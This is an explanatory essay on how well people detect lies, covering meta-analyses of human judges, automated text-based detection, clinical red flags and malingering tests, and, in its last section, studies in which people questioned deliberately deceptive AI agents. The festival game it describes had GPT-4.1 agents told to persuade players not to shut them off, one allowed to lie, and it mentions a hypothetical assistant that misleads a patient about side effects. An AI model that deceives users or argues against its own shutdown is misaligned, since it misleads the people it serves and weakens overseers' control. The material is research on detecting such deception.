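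In the studies Bond and DePaulo analysed, people judging whether others were lying were right 53.98 per cent of the time on average. The best group averaged 73 per cent and the worst 31, but fewer than one group in seven averaged more than 60. Much of this spread arose because many studies collected few judgments. After allowing for that, Bond and DePaulo estimate a standard deviation between studies of only 4.5 percentage points.

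Some researchers object to calling people's ability to detect lies trivial, because the difference in apparent honesty between truths and lies is larger than about 60 per cent of the effects that social psychologists study. That may be so, but an effect of that size can still be nearly useless to someone deciding whether to believe one statement.

### Why people recognise truths better than lies

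Judges recognised 61.34 per cent of the truths but only 47.55 per cent of the lies. The gap comes from their tendency to believe people, which researchers call truth bias. They called about 57 per cent of all messages true. Someone who said "true" at random 57 per cent of the time would be right about 57 per cent of the truths and 43 per cent of the lies. The judges did between four and five points better on both, so they had a little skill at recognising lies as well as truths, even though they missed more than half of the lies.

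Groups that caught more lies also tended to reject more truths. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the groups differed mostly in how readily they called something a lie, and much less in how well they distinguished lies from truths. If so, warning people to be more suspicious may not make them better judges. Those who follow the warning will catch more lies, but they will also disbelieve more honest speakers.

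The rates at which judges recognise truths and lies also make it possible to calculate what happens when lies are rarer or more common than in the experiments. The table holds both rates constant, although real judges might become more suspicious as lies became more common.

| Lies in 1,000 statements | Share of all judgments that are right | Share of "lie" judgments that are right | Share of believed statements that are lies |
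|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 6% | 4% |
| 500 | 54% | 55% | 46% |
| 800 | 50% | 83% | 77% |

When only 50 of the 1,000 statements are lies, the judge calls 391 statements lies and is right about 24 of them. He makes about 607 correct judgments in all, whereas someone who believed everything would make 950. His judgment also barely protects him from lies, since just over 4 per cent of the statements he believes are lies, compared with 5 per cent of all the statements.

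### How weak the behavioural signs are

*Cues to deception* (2003), a review led by Bella DePaulo, combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible signs of lying. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming and more tense than people telling the truth, and their stories were less compelling. Their accounts also had fewer ordinary imperfections, such as self-corrections. But many of the behaviours had no discernible link to lying, or only a weak one.

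Even the signs of lying that seemed to work may be weaker than reported. Journals tend to publish studies that find an effect, and small studies often find one only when chance has exaggerated it. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to argue that these problems may have greatly inflated many of the published effect sizes.

People nevertheless have firm ideas about how liars behave. According to Levine (2018), people everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people imagine liars as tormented by guilt. Most liars don't look tormented, because most lies are small and cause little guilt, but an honest person who desperately wants to be believed might. In Bond and DePaulo's data, speakers with a strong reason to be believed did look more deceptive.

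In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Hartwig and Bond tested whether judges fail because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to find. The weak signs in DePaulo's review favour the second explanation, since even a judge who knew exactly what to look for would have little evidence to use. Hartwig and Bond also found a correlation of 0.59 between how incompetent speakers seemed and how deceptive people judged them to be. If people judge AI assistants the same way, they will rarely suspect them of deception, because the assistants write fluently about almost anything and so seem competent.

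### Truth-default theory

The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains truth bias with truth-default theory. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) summarises it as the view that people are honest by default and believe others by default. The belief is passive, meaning that the possibility of a lie usually doesn't occur to the hearer. Burge's right to believe is similar, but it concerns what people are entitled to do rather than what they actually do.

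The default works well as long as most speakers are honest, for the reason shown in the first row of the table, but it also means that liars often succeed at first. Levine thinks people mostly discover lies later, from evidence or a confession, and seldom from the speaker's demeanour. The usual experiment includes neither evidence nor confessions, and contains far more lies than everyday conversation. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data in light of this theory, with particular attention to the even split between truths and lies.

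The man with the dizziness could check the evidence in the leaflet today, but if he believes the assistant by default, he has no reason to, and he may take the tablets for another month before he opens it. A confession from the assistant would help him less. People believe confessions partly because the person confessing to a lie usually loses something by it, but an assistant that gives way to any objection loses nothing.

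### Why 54 per cent is not a fixed limit

Outside the laboratory, people usually know more than the judges in these experiments did. Suppose an employee says he was ill on Friday. His manager may know that he is often ill on Fridays, can ask which doctor he saw, and may see a photograph of him on a beach that day. The judges in most of Bond and DePaulo's studies saw a stranger for less than a minute and couldn't ask questions. Only 12 per cent of the groups of judges had any special incentive to judge correctly. Clinicians who suspect that a patient is feigning illness can also use examinations and records.

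Good questions may also help. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) cite a meta-analysis in which interviews designed to make lying more mentally demanding led to 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 per cent for standard interviews. But they warn that researchers have often tested such methods on small samples, and on the same data used to develop them, which makes the methods look more accurate than they are.

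Higher stakes may not make lies easier to detect. *Cues to deception* found clearer signs of lying when speakers wanted to succeed, especially when their self-image was at stake rather than money. But Bond and DePaulo found that honest people also look more deceptive when they badly want to be believed, so judges may gain little.

Some psychologists think a few people are much better at detecting lies than everyone else. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that O'Sullivan and Ekman found a minority of psychotherapists who quickly spotted lies about feelings, and police officers who readily spotted suspects' lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo disagree, partly because short tests produce large measurement errors. For example, on a test with 16 messages, about 4 in every 100 people who guessed at random would get at least 12 right (75 per cent). Anyone who tests enough police officers will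 therefore find some who score well by luck. A few may really be gifted, but they would have to repeat their scores on a longer test to show it.

The 54 per cent figure is best understood as the accuracy people achieve when they have only a stranger's words and manner to judge by. Users can ask an AI assistant as many questions as they like, but if they rely only on the conversation, they still have no outside evidence to check its answers against.

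### Signs of lying in written text

The user of an AI assistant can't see a face, or hear a voice if the assistant only writes. The missing face may not matter much, since Bond and DePaulo found that people were more accurate at judging lies they could hear than lies they could only see. Psychologists also have reasons to expect signs of lying in the words themselves. Inventing a story takes effort, so liars might write simpler sentences. They might use "I" less often to distance themselves from what they say, and describe fewer sights, sounds and times than someone remembering a real event. They might also avoid details that somebody could check.

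In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) suspected that such signs had worked in earlier studies mainly because of how researchers had collected the texts. They call a text deceptive if its author argues for a claim without believing it, even if the claim is true.

For the first of three collections, called DEFABEL, researchers asked German speakers to write a convincing argument for a claim, such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion. Afterwards, the participants reported whether they believed the claim. People sometimes come to believe a claim by arguing for it, so participants in a second German collection and an English one began by choosing a claim they strongly believed and giving their reasons. They then wrote one argument for the claim and one for its opposite. To raise the stakes, the researchers promised a bonus for convincing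 arguments and told participants that the texts would appear in a public forum. The three collections contain 1,031, 968 and 804 texts.

None of the familiar signs had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three collections. In four older collections in English, some did, but the correlations were weak and not always in the same direction. For example, language that scored higher for sounding authentic was associated with honesty in two collections of opinions, but with deception in one of personal plans and one of statements on any subject.

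Computer models did no better. Velutharambath and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines the share of texts of a given kind that a model finds with the share of its labels of that kind that are correct. A language model trained on one of the older opinion collections scored close to 0.8, where guessing gives about 0.5, but models trained on the DEFABEL texts scored close to guessing. Large language models given only instructions, and sometimes a few examples, also did poorly on DEFABEL. With a simple instruction, they tended to label the texts honest. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the smaller models label more texts deceptive but did not make them reliably more accurate.

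Written deception may still leave signs. The texts were short, and someone arguing for the sake of a bonus that camels store water in their humps has much less at stake than a suspect with a false alibi. Some signs may also be too weak to show up in about 800 texts. But the task is closer to what the drug seller's assistant does than a police interview would be. The assistant also has to argue for a conclusion somebody else has chosen, and it can do so with plausible sentences, many of them true.

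### The 70 to 75 per cent ceiling

DEFABEL contrasts with a much larger literature in which computers seem to detect written lies fairly well. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of research on automatically detecting lies in typed or transcribed statements, and combined the results of 3,653 models tested on 97 datasets. For data in which half the statements are deceptive, the average accuracy was 74.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 71.2 to 77.4).

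That accuracy is far higher than unaided people achieve, but close to the 70 per cent reported for methods in which trained people score a statement's content by hand. The researchers therefore suggest that accuracy has reached a ceiling of 70 to 75 per cent. More advanced technology has hardly raised accuracy. Large language models, which researchers mostly used without special training for the task, were 1.2 percentage points less accurate than simpler statistical models.

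Even 74.4 per cent may be too high. Only 36 of the 289 reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. In others, people judged which statements looked deceptive, although people are bad at this. Fewer than a quarter of the models were tested on data from a separate source, and such testing lowered predicted accuracy by 4.7 points. In some earlier studies, a model trained to detect one kind of lie did no better than chance on another.

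The most widely reused data are hotel reviews, with genuine ones from TripAdvisor and fake ones from paid online workers. A model could do well on these by learning to distinguish travellers' writing from paid workers' writing, without learning anything about deception. The models also made poor use of base rates. When nine in ten statements belonged to the same class, their average predicted accuracy was 83.6 per cent, but a program that always named the larger class would have scored 90 per cent.

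"Ceiling" seems too strong a word for an average of such different tasks. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a few labelled examples and asked it to classify texts from three collections. It correctly classified 79.6 per cent of court transcripts and 74.5 per cent of hotel reviews, but only 55.7 per cent of people's descriptions of someone they liked or disliked. A model's score evidently depends heavily on which lies it has to detect and on how the researchers decided what counted as a lie. For the court transcripts, for instance, the labels came from trial outcomes.

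Markowitz and Levine had four language models judge whether 700 statements were true using the principles of seven theories of deception, sometimes with passages from the theorists' own work. Overall accuracy was 54.6 per cent, almost the same as for people, and adding the passages made no significant difference. The choice of theory changed how often the models called a statement true, from 32.2 to 88.1 per cent of the time, much more than it changed their accuracy, which ranged from 50.9 to 58.8 per cent. Bond and DePaulo found the same pattern among groups of people.

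### From human liars to machines

All of these figures measure how well judges read human speakers, and accuracy may change with the judge or the speaker. The table's calculations work for any source once the rates are known, but the rates for AI assistants could be different. Truth bias is a tendency of the judge, so it may well carry over to AI assistants, although people could be more or less suspicious of a program than of a stranger. Finding out would require experiments in which people face a deceptive AI.

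The signs of lying are less likely to carry over to AI assistants, because the reasons for expecting them are about people. An assistant that denies a side effect may not feel guilty or tense. It can add names, dates and sensory details to a false story as easily as to a true one, and it has no memory of the events in either case. Assistants may show signs that human liars don't, but studies of human liars can't reveal them, and Loconte and colleagues excluded deception by language models from their review.

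Most of the experiments also had judges choose only between truth and lie, but an assistant's user has to consider honest errors too. And 184 of the 289 reports on written lies dealt mainly with fabrication, so they offer little help with an assistant that misleads by leaving something out.

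## How clinicians use red flags, and how well the signs work

Unlike the judges in most lie-detection experiments, a doctor can usually look for more evidence before making a diagnosis. A patient's back pain might come from a strained muscle or a tumour. The doctor can ask him questions, and if he mentions that he had cancer five years ago, she can send him for a scan. The earlier cancer is a red flag, a sign that raises the probability of something serious enough to call for further investigation.

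Red flags for back pain date from the 1980s, according to *Chronic Low Back Pain*. They are a good test of the method because researchers have compared them with scans and with what later happened to thousands of patients.

### A reason to look further

Storari, Piai and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Definition of Red Flags in Musculoskeletal Care*, compared the definitions of red flags in 14 guidelines and reviews of guidelines. The wording varied, but every definition described signs or symptoms of possible serious disease that call for more tests or a referral. A patient with a red flag may not have the disease, and Storari and colleagues call red flags predictive guides rather than diagnostic tools. Finucane, Downie and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *International framework for red flags for potential serious spinal pathologies*.

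Doctors need red flags because serious causes of back pain are rare. *Red flags to screen for malignancy and fracture* (Downie, Williams and colleagues, 2013) reports that, among patients who see a family doctor or another first-contact clinician about back pain, 1 to 4 per cent have a spinal fracture and less than 1 per cent have cancer. Scanning everyone would expose nearly all of these patients to needless cost, worry and often radiation, but without any scans some tumours would keep growing undetected. Asking a question takes only a few seconds, so a doctor can ask every patient and scan only those whose answers worry her. A red flag lowers her threshold for scanning, so she might scan a man with a history of cancer for pain that she would otherwise leave alone for a month.

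Guidelines disagree about which signs should count. Downie and colleagues looked at eight guidelines that together endorsed 26 red flags for fracture and 27 for cancer, and no two had the same list for either condition. Guidelines also disagree about what to do next. Some recommend a scan if the patient has any red flag, while the American College of Physicians advises doctors to first consider how likely the disease is given the particular flags. Finucane's framework is meant to help clinicians decide. According to PT Products, it sets out how concerned a clinician should be and which action fits that level of concern.

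### How far a sign moves the odds

A likelihood ratio measures how much a sign should change a doctor's mind. It is the number of times more often the sign appears in patients with the condition than in patients without it:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

A sign with a likelihood ratio of 1 is equally common in people with and without the condition, so it carries no information. With any other ratio, a doctor converts the probability of the condition to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

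In a hypothetical example, 1 patient in 100 has a condition, and a sign of it has 80 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, so finding the sign raises the odds of the condition from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of about 4 per cent (4 / 103). Counting patients gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 patients, 80 of the 100 with the condition show the sign, and so do 1,980 of the 9,900 without it. Only 80 of the 2,060 patients with the sign therefore have the condition.

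The sign may still be useful, even though 96 per cent of the patients who show it don't have the disease. If the doctor scans only those patients, she finds 80 of the 100 cases with 2,060 scans instead of 10,000, but misses the other 20. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how much the disease harms people while it goes untreated and how burdensome a scan is for them, neither of which the likelihood ratio measures.

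The absence of a sign also has a likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which is 0.25 here. It lowers the probability of the condition from 1 per cent to about 0.25 per cent. A doctor could easily overrate this reduction, since 99 per cent of her patients did not have the condition to begin with.

NEJM Journal Watch reports that 8 per cent of nearly 10,000 back-pain patients at a university spine practice had a serious disorder. At that base rate, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the probability of a serious disorder to about 26 per cent, so a specialist may be right to act on it even though a family doctor would be right to ignore it.

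### Which signs carried information

Downie and colleagues found 14 studies that had tested 53 red flags for fracture or cancer against scans or long-term follow-up. The studies differed too much in methods and definitions for the reviewers to pool the results, so each figure in the table comes from a single study. The "before" column contains typical base rates that the reviewers chose from the sounder studies.

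| Sign and setting | Suspected condition | Probability before | Probability with the sign (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier cancer, primary care | Cancer | 0.5% | 7% (3 to 16) |
| Earlier cancer, emergency department | Cancer | 1.5% | 33% (22 to 46) |
| Older age, primary care | Fracture | 1% | 9% (3 to 25) |
| Severe trauma, primary care | Fracture | 1% | 11% (8 to 16) |
| Prolonged use of corticosteroids, primary care | Fracture | 1% | 33% (10 to 67) |
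| Bruise or graze, emergency department | Fracture | 5% | 62% (49 to 74) |
| Any three of: female, over 70, severe trauma, prolonged corticosteroids; primary care | Fracture | 1% | 90% (34 to 99) |

Most of the other signs were of little use. Unexplained weight loss, one of the best-known warnings of cancer, left the probability of cancer below 3 per cent, as did older age and a failure to improve after a month. Pain in the upper or middle back had a likelihood ratio of about 1 for cancer, so a doctor would learn nothing from it. Small differences in wording also mattered a lot. Prolonged use of corticosteroids, which can weaken bones, raised the probability of a fracture to 33 per cent in one study, whereas use of any length raised it to only 4 per cent in another.

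Ten years later, Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in systematic reviews, published an update, *Use of red flags to screen for vertebral fractures* (2023). It covered evidence up to July 2022 and identified the same four signs: corticosteroids, older age, trauma, and a bruise or graze. It found most of the others not useful. The accuracy of even these four signs is poorly measured. For corticosteroids and fractures of unspecified type, the likelihood ratio was 48.5 in one primary-care study and 3.97 in another, and the second estimate had a confidence interval from 0.20 to 79.15. That interval includes values below 1, which would mean the sign makes a fracture less likely.

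Cancer is harder to study because it is rare. Cochrane's *Physician use of red flags to screen for cancer* combined six family-practice studies with more than 6,600 patients, among whom researchers found only 21 tumours. A history of cancer was again the most useful sign. Signs such as being over 50 or not improving within a month had high false-positive rates, and the reviewers advised doctors not to suspect cancer because of a single red flag.

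Combining signs helps, though not always as much as it would if the signs were independent. *Diagnostic Utility of Red Flags for Detecting Spinal Malignancies* (Notarangelo, Margelli and colleagues, 2025) reports data from a spine centre in which a history of cancer had a likelihood ratio of 7.25. Weight loss had a sensitivity of 8.2 per cent and a specificity of 95.6 per cent, giving a ratio of about 1.9. If the two signs were independent, a patient with both would have a combined ratio of about 13.5, but the reported ratio was 10.25. The gap may be chance, but we would also expect it if the signs overlap, since people who have had cancer may lose weight for reasons connected with it.

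### False alarms and missed disease

The clearest evidence on false alarms comes from a Sydney study, *Prevalence of and screening for serious spinal pathology* (2009), which followed 1,172 patients for a year after they first saw a primary-care clinician about new back pain. At the first visit, the clinicians asked 25 red-flag questions, and 80.4 per cent of the patients had at least one flag. Eleven patients (0.9 per cent) had a serious disease, and eight of the eleven had fractures.

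A clinician who scanned everyone with a flag would therefore have ordered about 942 scans and found at most eleven cases. Even if all eleven patients had a flag, the likelihood ratio for having at least one would be only about 1.25. Downie and colleagues call the advice to scan on any single flag unwise for this reason. Each sign on a long list may be fairly uncommon in healthy people, but the chance that a healthy person has at least one grows as the list gets longer.

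The Sydney clinicians did much better when they made an overall diagnosis. They identified five of the eleven serious cases, missed six, and wrongly diagnosed a serious disease in six other patients. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 88, far higher than for any single sign in the reviews, although with so few cases, one more or one fewer would change it considerably. Presumably they weighed the flags against each other and against everything else they saw, instead of counting them. Some lists even include the clinician's own hunch. *When Is Imaging Appropriate for a Patient With Low Back Pain?* lists "strong clinical suspicion" among the red flags for cancer.

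Patients with serious disease often have no red flags. In *Red Flags for Low Back Pain Are Not Always Really Red* (2018), a study of 9,940 patients at a spine centre, 64 per cent of those with spinal cancer had none of the flags associated with it. Some flags were also nearly worthless when present. Pain at night was a false alarm for infection more than 96 per cent of the time in patients who had no recent infection, fever, chills or sweating.

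Notarangelo and colleagues, however, cite a set of four signs (age over 50, earlier cancer, unexplained weight loss and no improvement after a month) with a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of 60 per cent, presumably counting any one of the four as a positive result. By those figures, a patient with none of the signs almost certainly doesn't have cancer. Notarangelo and colleagues warn that this evidence is indirect, and a study with only a handful of tumours can easily reach 100 per cent sensitivity by chance. The larger study's 64 per cent seems the safer guide, at least for patients seen at a spine centre.

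*Red flag screening for low back pain* (2017) concludes that red flags don't work as a screen, because a screen has to be good at ruling out serious causes and the absence of red flags rules them out for hardly anyone. It recommends watchful waiting, in which the doctor treats the pain as ordinary but monitors it. Watchful waiting is also a form of investigation. It suits fractures, which generally don't need emergency treatment according to Cochrane's *Physician use of red flags to screen for fractured vertebrae*, but not conditions that need treatment within 48 hours.

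PT Products quotes Finucane's defence that red flags "remain the best tools available" for raising suspicion, provided that the clinician also takes a thorough history and examines the patient. A few signs justify a search under both positions, but neither position gives a doctor grounds to tell a patient that he is healthy because he has no flags.

### Red flags for a patient who is pretending

Psychiatrists also have red flags for malingering, which means faking or exaggerating illness for gain. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, tells clinicians to consider it when a patient shows some combination of these features: involvement in a legal case, complaints that objective findings don't support, a failure to cooperate fully, and antisocial personality disorder.

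*Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* (2022) objects that at least half of forensic patients, whom clinicians assess for legal purposes, show two or more of these features. Suppose that 20 out of 100 such patients are feigning, the middle of the 10 to 30 per cent range that the paper cites for criminal and civil cases. If 50 of the 100 show two or more features, then at most 40 per cent of those suspected under the manual are feigning, even if the features catch every feigner. The features also do a poor job of separating feigning patients from genuine ones, because someone whose back really was injured in a car crash has good reason to sue the driver.

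Clinicians who rely on their own impressions do no better. The same paper describes a 2002 experiment in which Hickling and colleagues sent six actors to a treatment centre to simulate post-traumatic stress disorder. At first, the clinicians didn't detect them. After the researchers revealed that some patients were simulating, the clinicians identified 50 per cent of the actors, but they also judged 57 per cent of the genuine patients to be simulating. They were therefore slightly more likely to suspect a genuine patient than an actor (a likelihood ratio of about 0.9), although with only six actors the exact ratio means little. The change after the warning fits Bond and DePaulo's finding that ordinary judges differ mostly in how suspicious they are.

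*Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* also cites a review of 12 studies by Rosen and Phillips, who advised "the wise clinician" to be "less than certain" about whether patients report their symptoms truthfully, and points to later work in clinics and courts that supports this advice. In one of these later studies, 31 neuropsychologists in five Dutch hospitals read their patients' files, interviewed them, and predicted who would do badly on two formal tests for feigning. Of the 203 patients in the analysis, 30 failed both tests and 173 passed both. The neuropsychologists had predicted poor results for 16 of the 30 who failed and 35 of the 173 who passed.

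So the neuropsychologists had some skill. Their suspicion had a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, but more than two thirds of the patients they suspected passed both tests. Overall, 76 per cent of their predictions were right, whereas someone who trusted every patient would have been right 85 per cent of the time. Failing both tests doesn't prove that a patient was feigning, so these figures measure only how well the predictions agreed with the tests. The neuropsychologists had ten years of experience on average, and many said that taking part in the study had made them more alert than usual.

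### How formal validity tests work

The formal tests do better because they don't depend on the patient's manner. They use tasks on which someone who is pretending will probably behave differently from someone who is ill. *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* describes two of them. In the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology, patients answer questions about atypical symptoms. Genuine patients recognise few of them, but a person who wants to seem ill and doesn't know what the illness is like may claim many. In the Amsterdam Short-Term Memory test, patients try to recognise words. The task looks hard but is so easy that even people with brain damage do fairly well, so a low score suggests that someone isn't trying.

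In research where volunteers pretended to be ill, the symptom inventory flagged about 90 per cent of them and fewer than 10 per cent of the others, a likelihood ratio of at least 9. The memory test has a sensitivity of 91 per cent and a false-positive rate below 12 per cent, a ratio of at least 7.6. If 10 per cent of a clinic's patients feign, a patient who fails the inventory has about a 50 per cent chance of feigning. Failing the memory test as well raises that to about 88 per cent, provided the two tests' errors are independent. Goldman's formula sets the same condition for a second expert.

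A patient can also give himself away by doing too badly. On a test with two choices per question, someone who remembers nothing gets about half the answers right by guessing, so someone who scores well below half has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them. MDedge describes such a score as the closest thing to a gold standard for malingering short of a confession, although few malingerers score that low. It adds that malingerers who know beforehand which tests to expect and how to approach them are harder to detect. A failed test also doesn't show that a patient is healthy, because people with real injuries sometimes exaggerate them.

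These tests help only if clinicians accept the results, including passing ones. *Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* gave 42 psychologists and psychiatrists an invented case full of the manual's red flags. A 55-year-old asylum seeker with a criminal record reported headaches and disturbing memories as he faced having to leave the country, and he had never seen the neurologist his doctor recommended. The experts then learned in separate steps that he had passed the symptom inventory and the memory test. After each step, they rated how likely he was to be feigning and how confident they were.

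The researchers averaged the two ratings into a suspicion score from 0 to 100. It stayed near the middle throughout, at about 58 for forensic experts and 51 for the others. By the likelihood ratios, an estimate that started at a 50 per cent chance of feigning should have dropped to about 10 per cent after the first test and about 1 per cent after the second. Averaging the ratings may make the experts look somewhat worse than they were, because an expert could become more confident that the man was honest and still end up with the same score. But that doesn't fully explain the results, because 48 per cent of the forensic experts and 25 per cent of the others, averaged over the steps, would have mentioned a suspicion of feigning in their report. In a later experiment, the researchers taught psychology students about the weaknesses of the manual's profile and the value of a passed test, but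 the students' judgments stayed much the same.

A red flag justifies an investigation on the assumption that a negative result will remove the suspicion. If clinicians remain suspicious after a negative result, they are treating the flag as a diagnosis, which could undermine the whole method.

### Actors in the surgery, and Rosenhan's hospitals

Doctors in ordinary practice sometimes meet actors too. Researchers measuring the quality of care send people with a rehearsed complaint to doctors as new patients, and call them unannounced standardised patients. The doctors have usually agreed that an actor may come, but they don't know when or with what complaint. Detection rates vary a good deal between studies, and many actors get through a whole consultation without the doctor noticing.

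It would be unfair to call this a failure, because a doctor has good reason to treat a patient's complaint as real, and the actor takes advantage of that. Suppose that a doctor sees 1,000 patients during such a study and one of them is an actor. Even if she were remarkably good at spotting actors, with a likelihood ratio of 20, a patient she suspected would have only about a 2 per cent chance of being the actor. If she challenged every patient she suspected, she would insult about 50 sick people for every actor she caught.

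The most famous study of fake patients, "On Being Sane in Insane Places" (*Science*, 1973), claimed far more. The psychologist David Rosenhan reported that eight healthy people, including himself, went to 12 American psychiatric hospitals and said they heard voices saying "empty", "hollow" and "thud". Every hospital admitted them, nearly always with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. According to Rosenhan, they then behaved normally but stayed 19 days on average, and no staff member exposed them, although some other patients suspected them.

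Rosenhan then told a teaching hospital that one or more fake patients would seek admission during the next three months. Staff rated 193 new patients, and for 41 of them, at least one staff member was confident that the patient was a fake. Rosenhan said he had sent none.

Critics objected that the study didn't support its conclusion. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer argued in 1975 that a doctor who hears a patient report voices has little reason to suspect a trick. He also noted that the hospitals discharged the fake patients with a diagnosis of schizophrenia "in remission", a label psychiatrists rarely used, which suggests that the staff had noticed the patients were behaving normally.

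Rosenhan himself may have deceived *Science*, which published his study, and two generations of psychology students. The journalist Susannah Cahalan obtained records of his own hospital stay for her book *The Great Pretender* (2019). They show that he had described much more serious symptoms than he admitted in the article, including thoughts of suicide. Cahalan could find only two of the other participants, and she came to suspect that Rosenhan had invented some of the rest. One of the two had enjoyed his stay, and Rosenhan had left him out of the results.

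Nobody should now rely on Rosenhan's numbers. His story about the teaching hospital resembles what Hickling's clinicians did after they were warned, but that doesn't make it true. The claim that warned clinicians begin to suspect honest patients has to rest on Hickling's small experiment and the research on ordinary judges.

### When to trust a clinician's intuition

In Sydney, clinicians' overall judgment worked better than any single red flag, but Hickling's clinicians did about as well as chance. "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, helps to explain the difference. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose hunches were often right. They agreed that a professional's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for some signs to predict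 what will happen, and the professional has had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with good feedback.

They also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. People feel sure when a story seems coherent to them, which can happen just as easily when it is wrong.

One of their examples is a group of nurses in intensive care for newborns, who could sometimes tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test was positive. Infections change a baby's colour and behaviour in fairly regular ways, and a nurse there sees many babies and soon finds out which were ill. An anaesthetist can learn even more easily, because the patient's blood pressure may show within minutes that she misjudged a dose. A psychotherapist can learn in the same way how a patient will react to a remark, but has far less chance to learn how that patient will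 be doing in five years.

Judgments about back pain fall somewhere in between. A fracture after a bad fall is a fairly regular event, and an X-ray can confirm it quickly. Eight of the eleven serious cases in Sydney were fractures, which may partly explain why the clinicians did as well as they did. But there were only 21 spinal tumours among some 6,600 patients. At that rate, a family doctor who saw 100 new patients with back pain each year would meet one about every three years, and if she missed it, she might not find out for months. Few people could learn a pattern from so little practice. A rule such as "ask about earlier cancer" is more useful for spinal cancer, because it draws on thousands of patients whom no single doctor has seen.

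Feigned illness meets neither condition. The outward signs of lying are weak and irregular, and someone who knows what clinicians look for can change his behaviour accordingly. Clinicians also get almost no feedback. A patient who feigns successfully leaves with a diagnosis, and his doctor remembers an ordinary case. If she wrongly suspects an honest patient, he cannot prove that he is in pain, so she may remember him as someone she caught feigning. Years of such practice could easily make a clinician more confident without making her more accurate.

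Researchers can supply some of the feedback that clinicians lack. The Sydney study followed its patients for a year, which revealed the six serious cases that its clinicians had missed. Feigning is harder to study this way because people who get away with it rarely admit it later. Experimenters mostly have to ask volunteers to feign, and a volunteer who fakes a bad memory for an afternoon may not behave like someone who stands to lose a disability pension.

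## Experiments in which people faced a deceptive AI

Researchers can stage deception by an AI assistant more easily than feigned illness, because they can instruct a model to mislead people and then know which of its answers were meant to mislead. Several groups ran such experiments with human participants in 2025 and 2026.

In some experiments, researchers told participants that an AI might deceive them and asked them to catch it. In others, participants thought they were choosing a book or getting advice, and learned about the deception only afterwards. Levine's truth-default theory predicts that this difference will matter a great deal, because people usually don't consider that they might be hearing a lie. Warned participants are already considering it, so their scores can't measure how often an ordinary user would become suspicious.

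### An interrogation game at a science festival

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game that ran for three days at an Italian science festival. At a shared computer, each player read a short case file about an invented crime and questioned two AI agents, labelled IA-1 and IA-2. Players knew that exactly one agent had permission to deceive. They could ask each agent up to four questions, in any order, and neither agent saw the other's conversation. Players then chose which agent to shut off, and the game revealed whether they had picked the deceiver.

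Both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had instructions to persuade the detective to keep them on. The honest agent always had to tell the truth. The guilty one could lie or mislead where that helped it survive, but it didn't have to. In the riddle of two guards, one who always lies and one who never does, a traveller can find the safe door by asking either guard what the other would say. This method fails if the liar sometimes tells the truth, as the guilty agent could. Players tried such questions in about 7 per cent of sessions and did no better than usual.

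Players finished 415 games and picked the deceiver in 235 of them (56.6 per cent). The margin of sampling error is about five points either way, so the players were probably better than chance, but not by much.

The players were even worse at detecting deception than their score suggests, because choosing between two agents is easier than judging one alone. In a standard model of such choices, each agent gives the player some impression of how suspicious it is. These impressions vary along a bell curve, and the curve for deceptive agents lies *d* standard deviations above the curve for honest ones. Someone who picks the more suspicious of two agents is right with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to a given point. Someone who judges agents one at a time, when half are deceptive, is right with probability at most Φ(*d*/2). A score of 56.6 per cent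 implies a *d* of about 0.24, which would give about 55 per cent for single agents, close to the 54 per cent averaged by Bond and DePaulo's judges, who watched human speakers.

The crime may have affected how often players were right, but the differences could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The crime was known for only 322 of the games. Players were right in 59.9 per cent of those about an insulting email, 55.4 per cent of those about stolen bank passwords, and 46.7 per cent of those about a supervillain disguised as a superhero. In the supervillain games, the deceptive agent had to keep up a false identity as well as a false alibi.

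### Questions and accusations

Asking more questions didn't help. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4 per cent of the time, almost exactly the overall average. Many put nearly the same questions to both agents, but players who did this more were not reliably more accurate. Questions about specific facts, such as timestamps or access logs, didn't help either. Sessions that contained one ended in a correct verdict 52.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.5 per cent for the rest. This is less surprising given that the crime was invented and players had no records to check the answers against.

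In 37.1 per cent of sessions, the player accused an agent outright, for example by telling it that it was lying. These players were right 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for players who accused nobody. The percentages correspond to 78 correct verdicts out of 154 and 157 out of 261. Candussio and colleagues don't report a significance test, but if accusations made no difference to accuracy, a gap at least this large would arise about 6 per cent of the time.

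If the gap is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Candussio and colleagues suggest that accusers had already settled on a suspect, and that the accusation gave the agent a chance to deny it convincingly. Alternatively, players may have accused an agent because they had learned nothing from their earlier questions, in which case the accusation itself did no harm. Either way, the man with the dizziness has little reason to expect much from asking his assistant whether it is lying.

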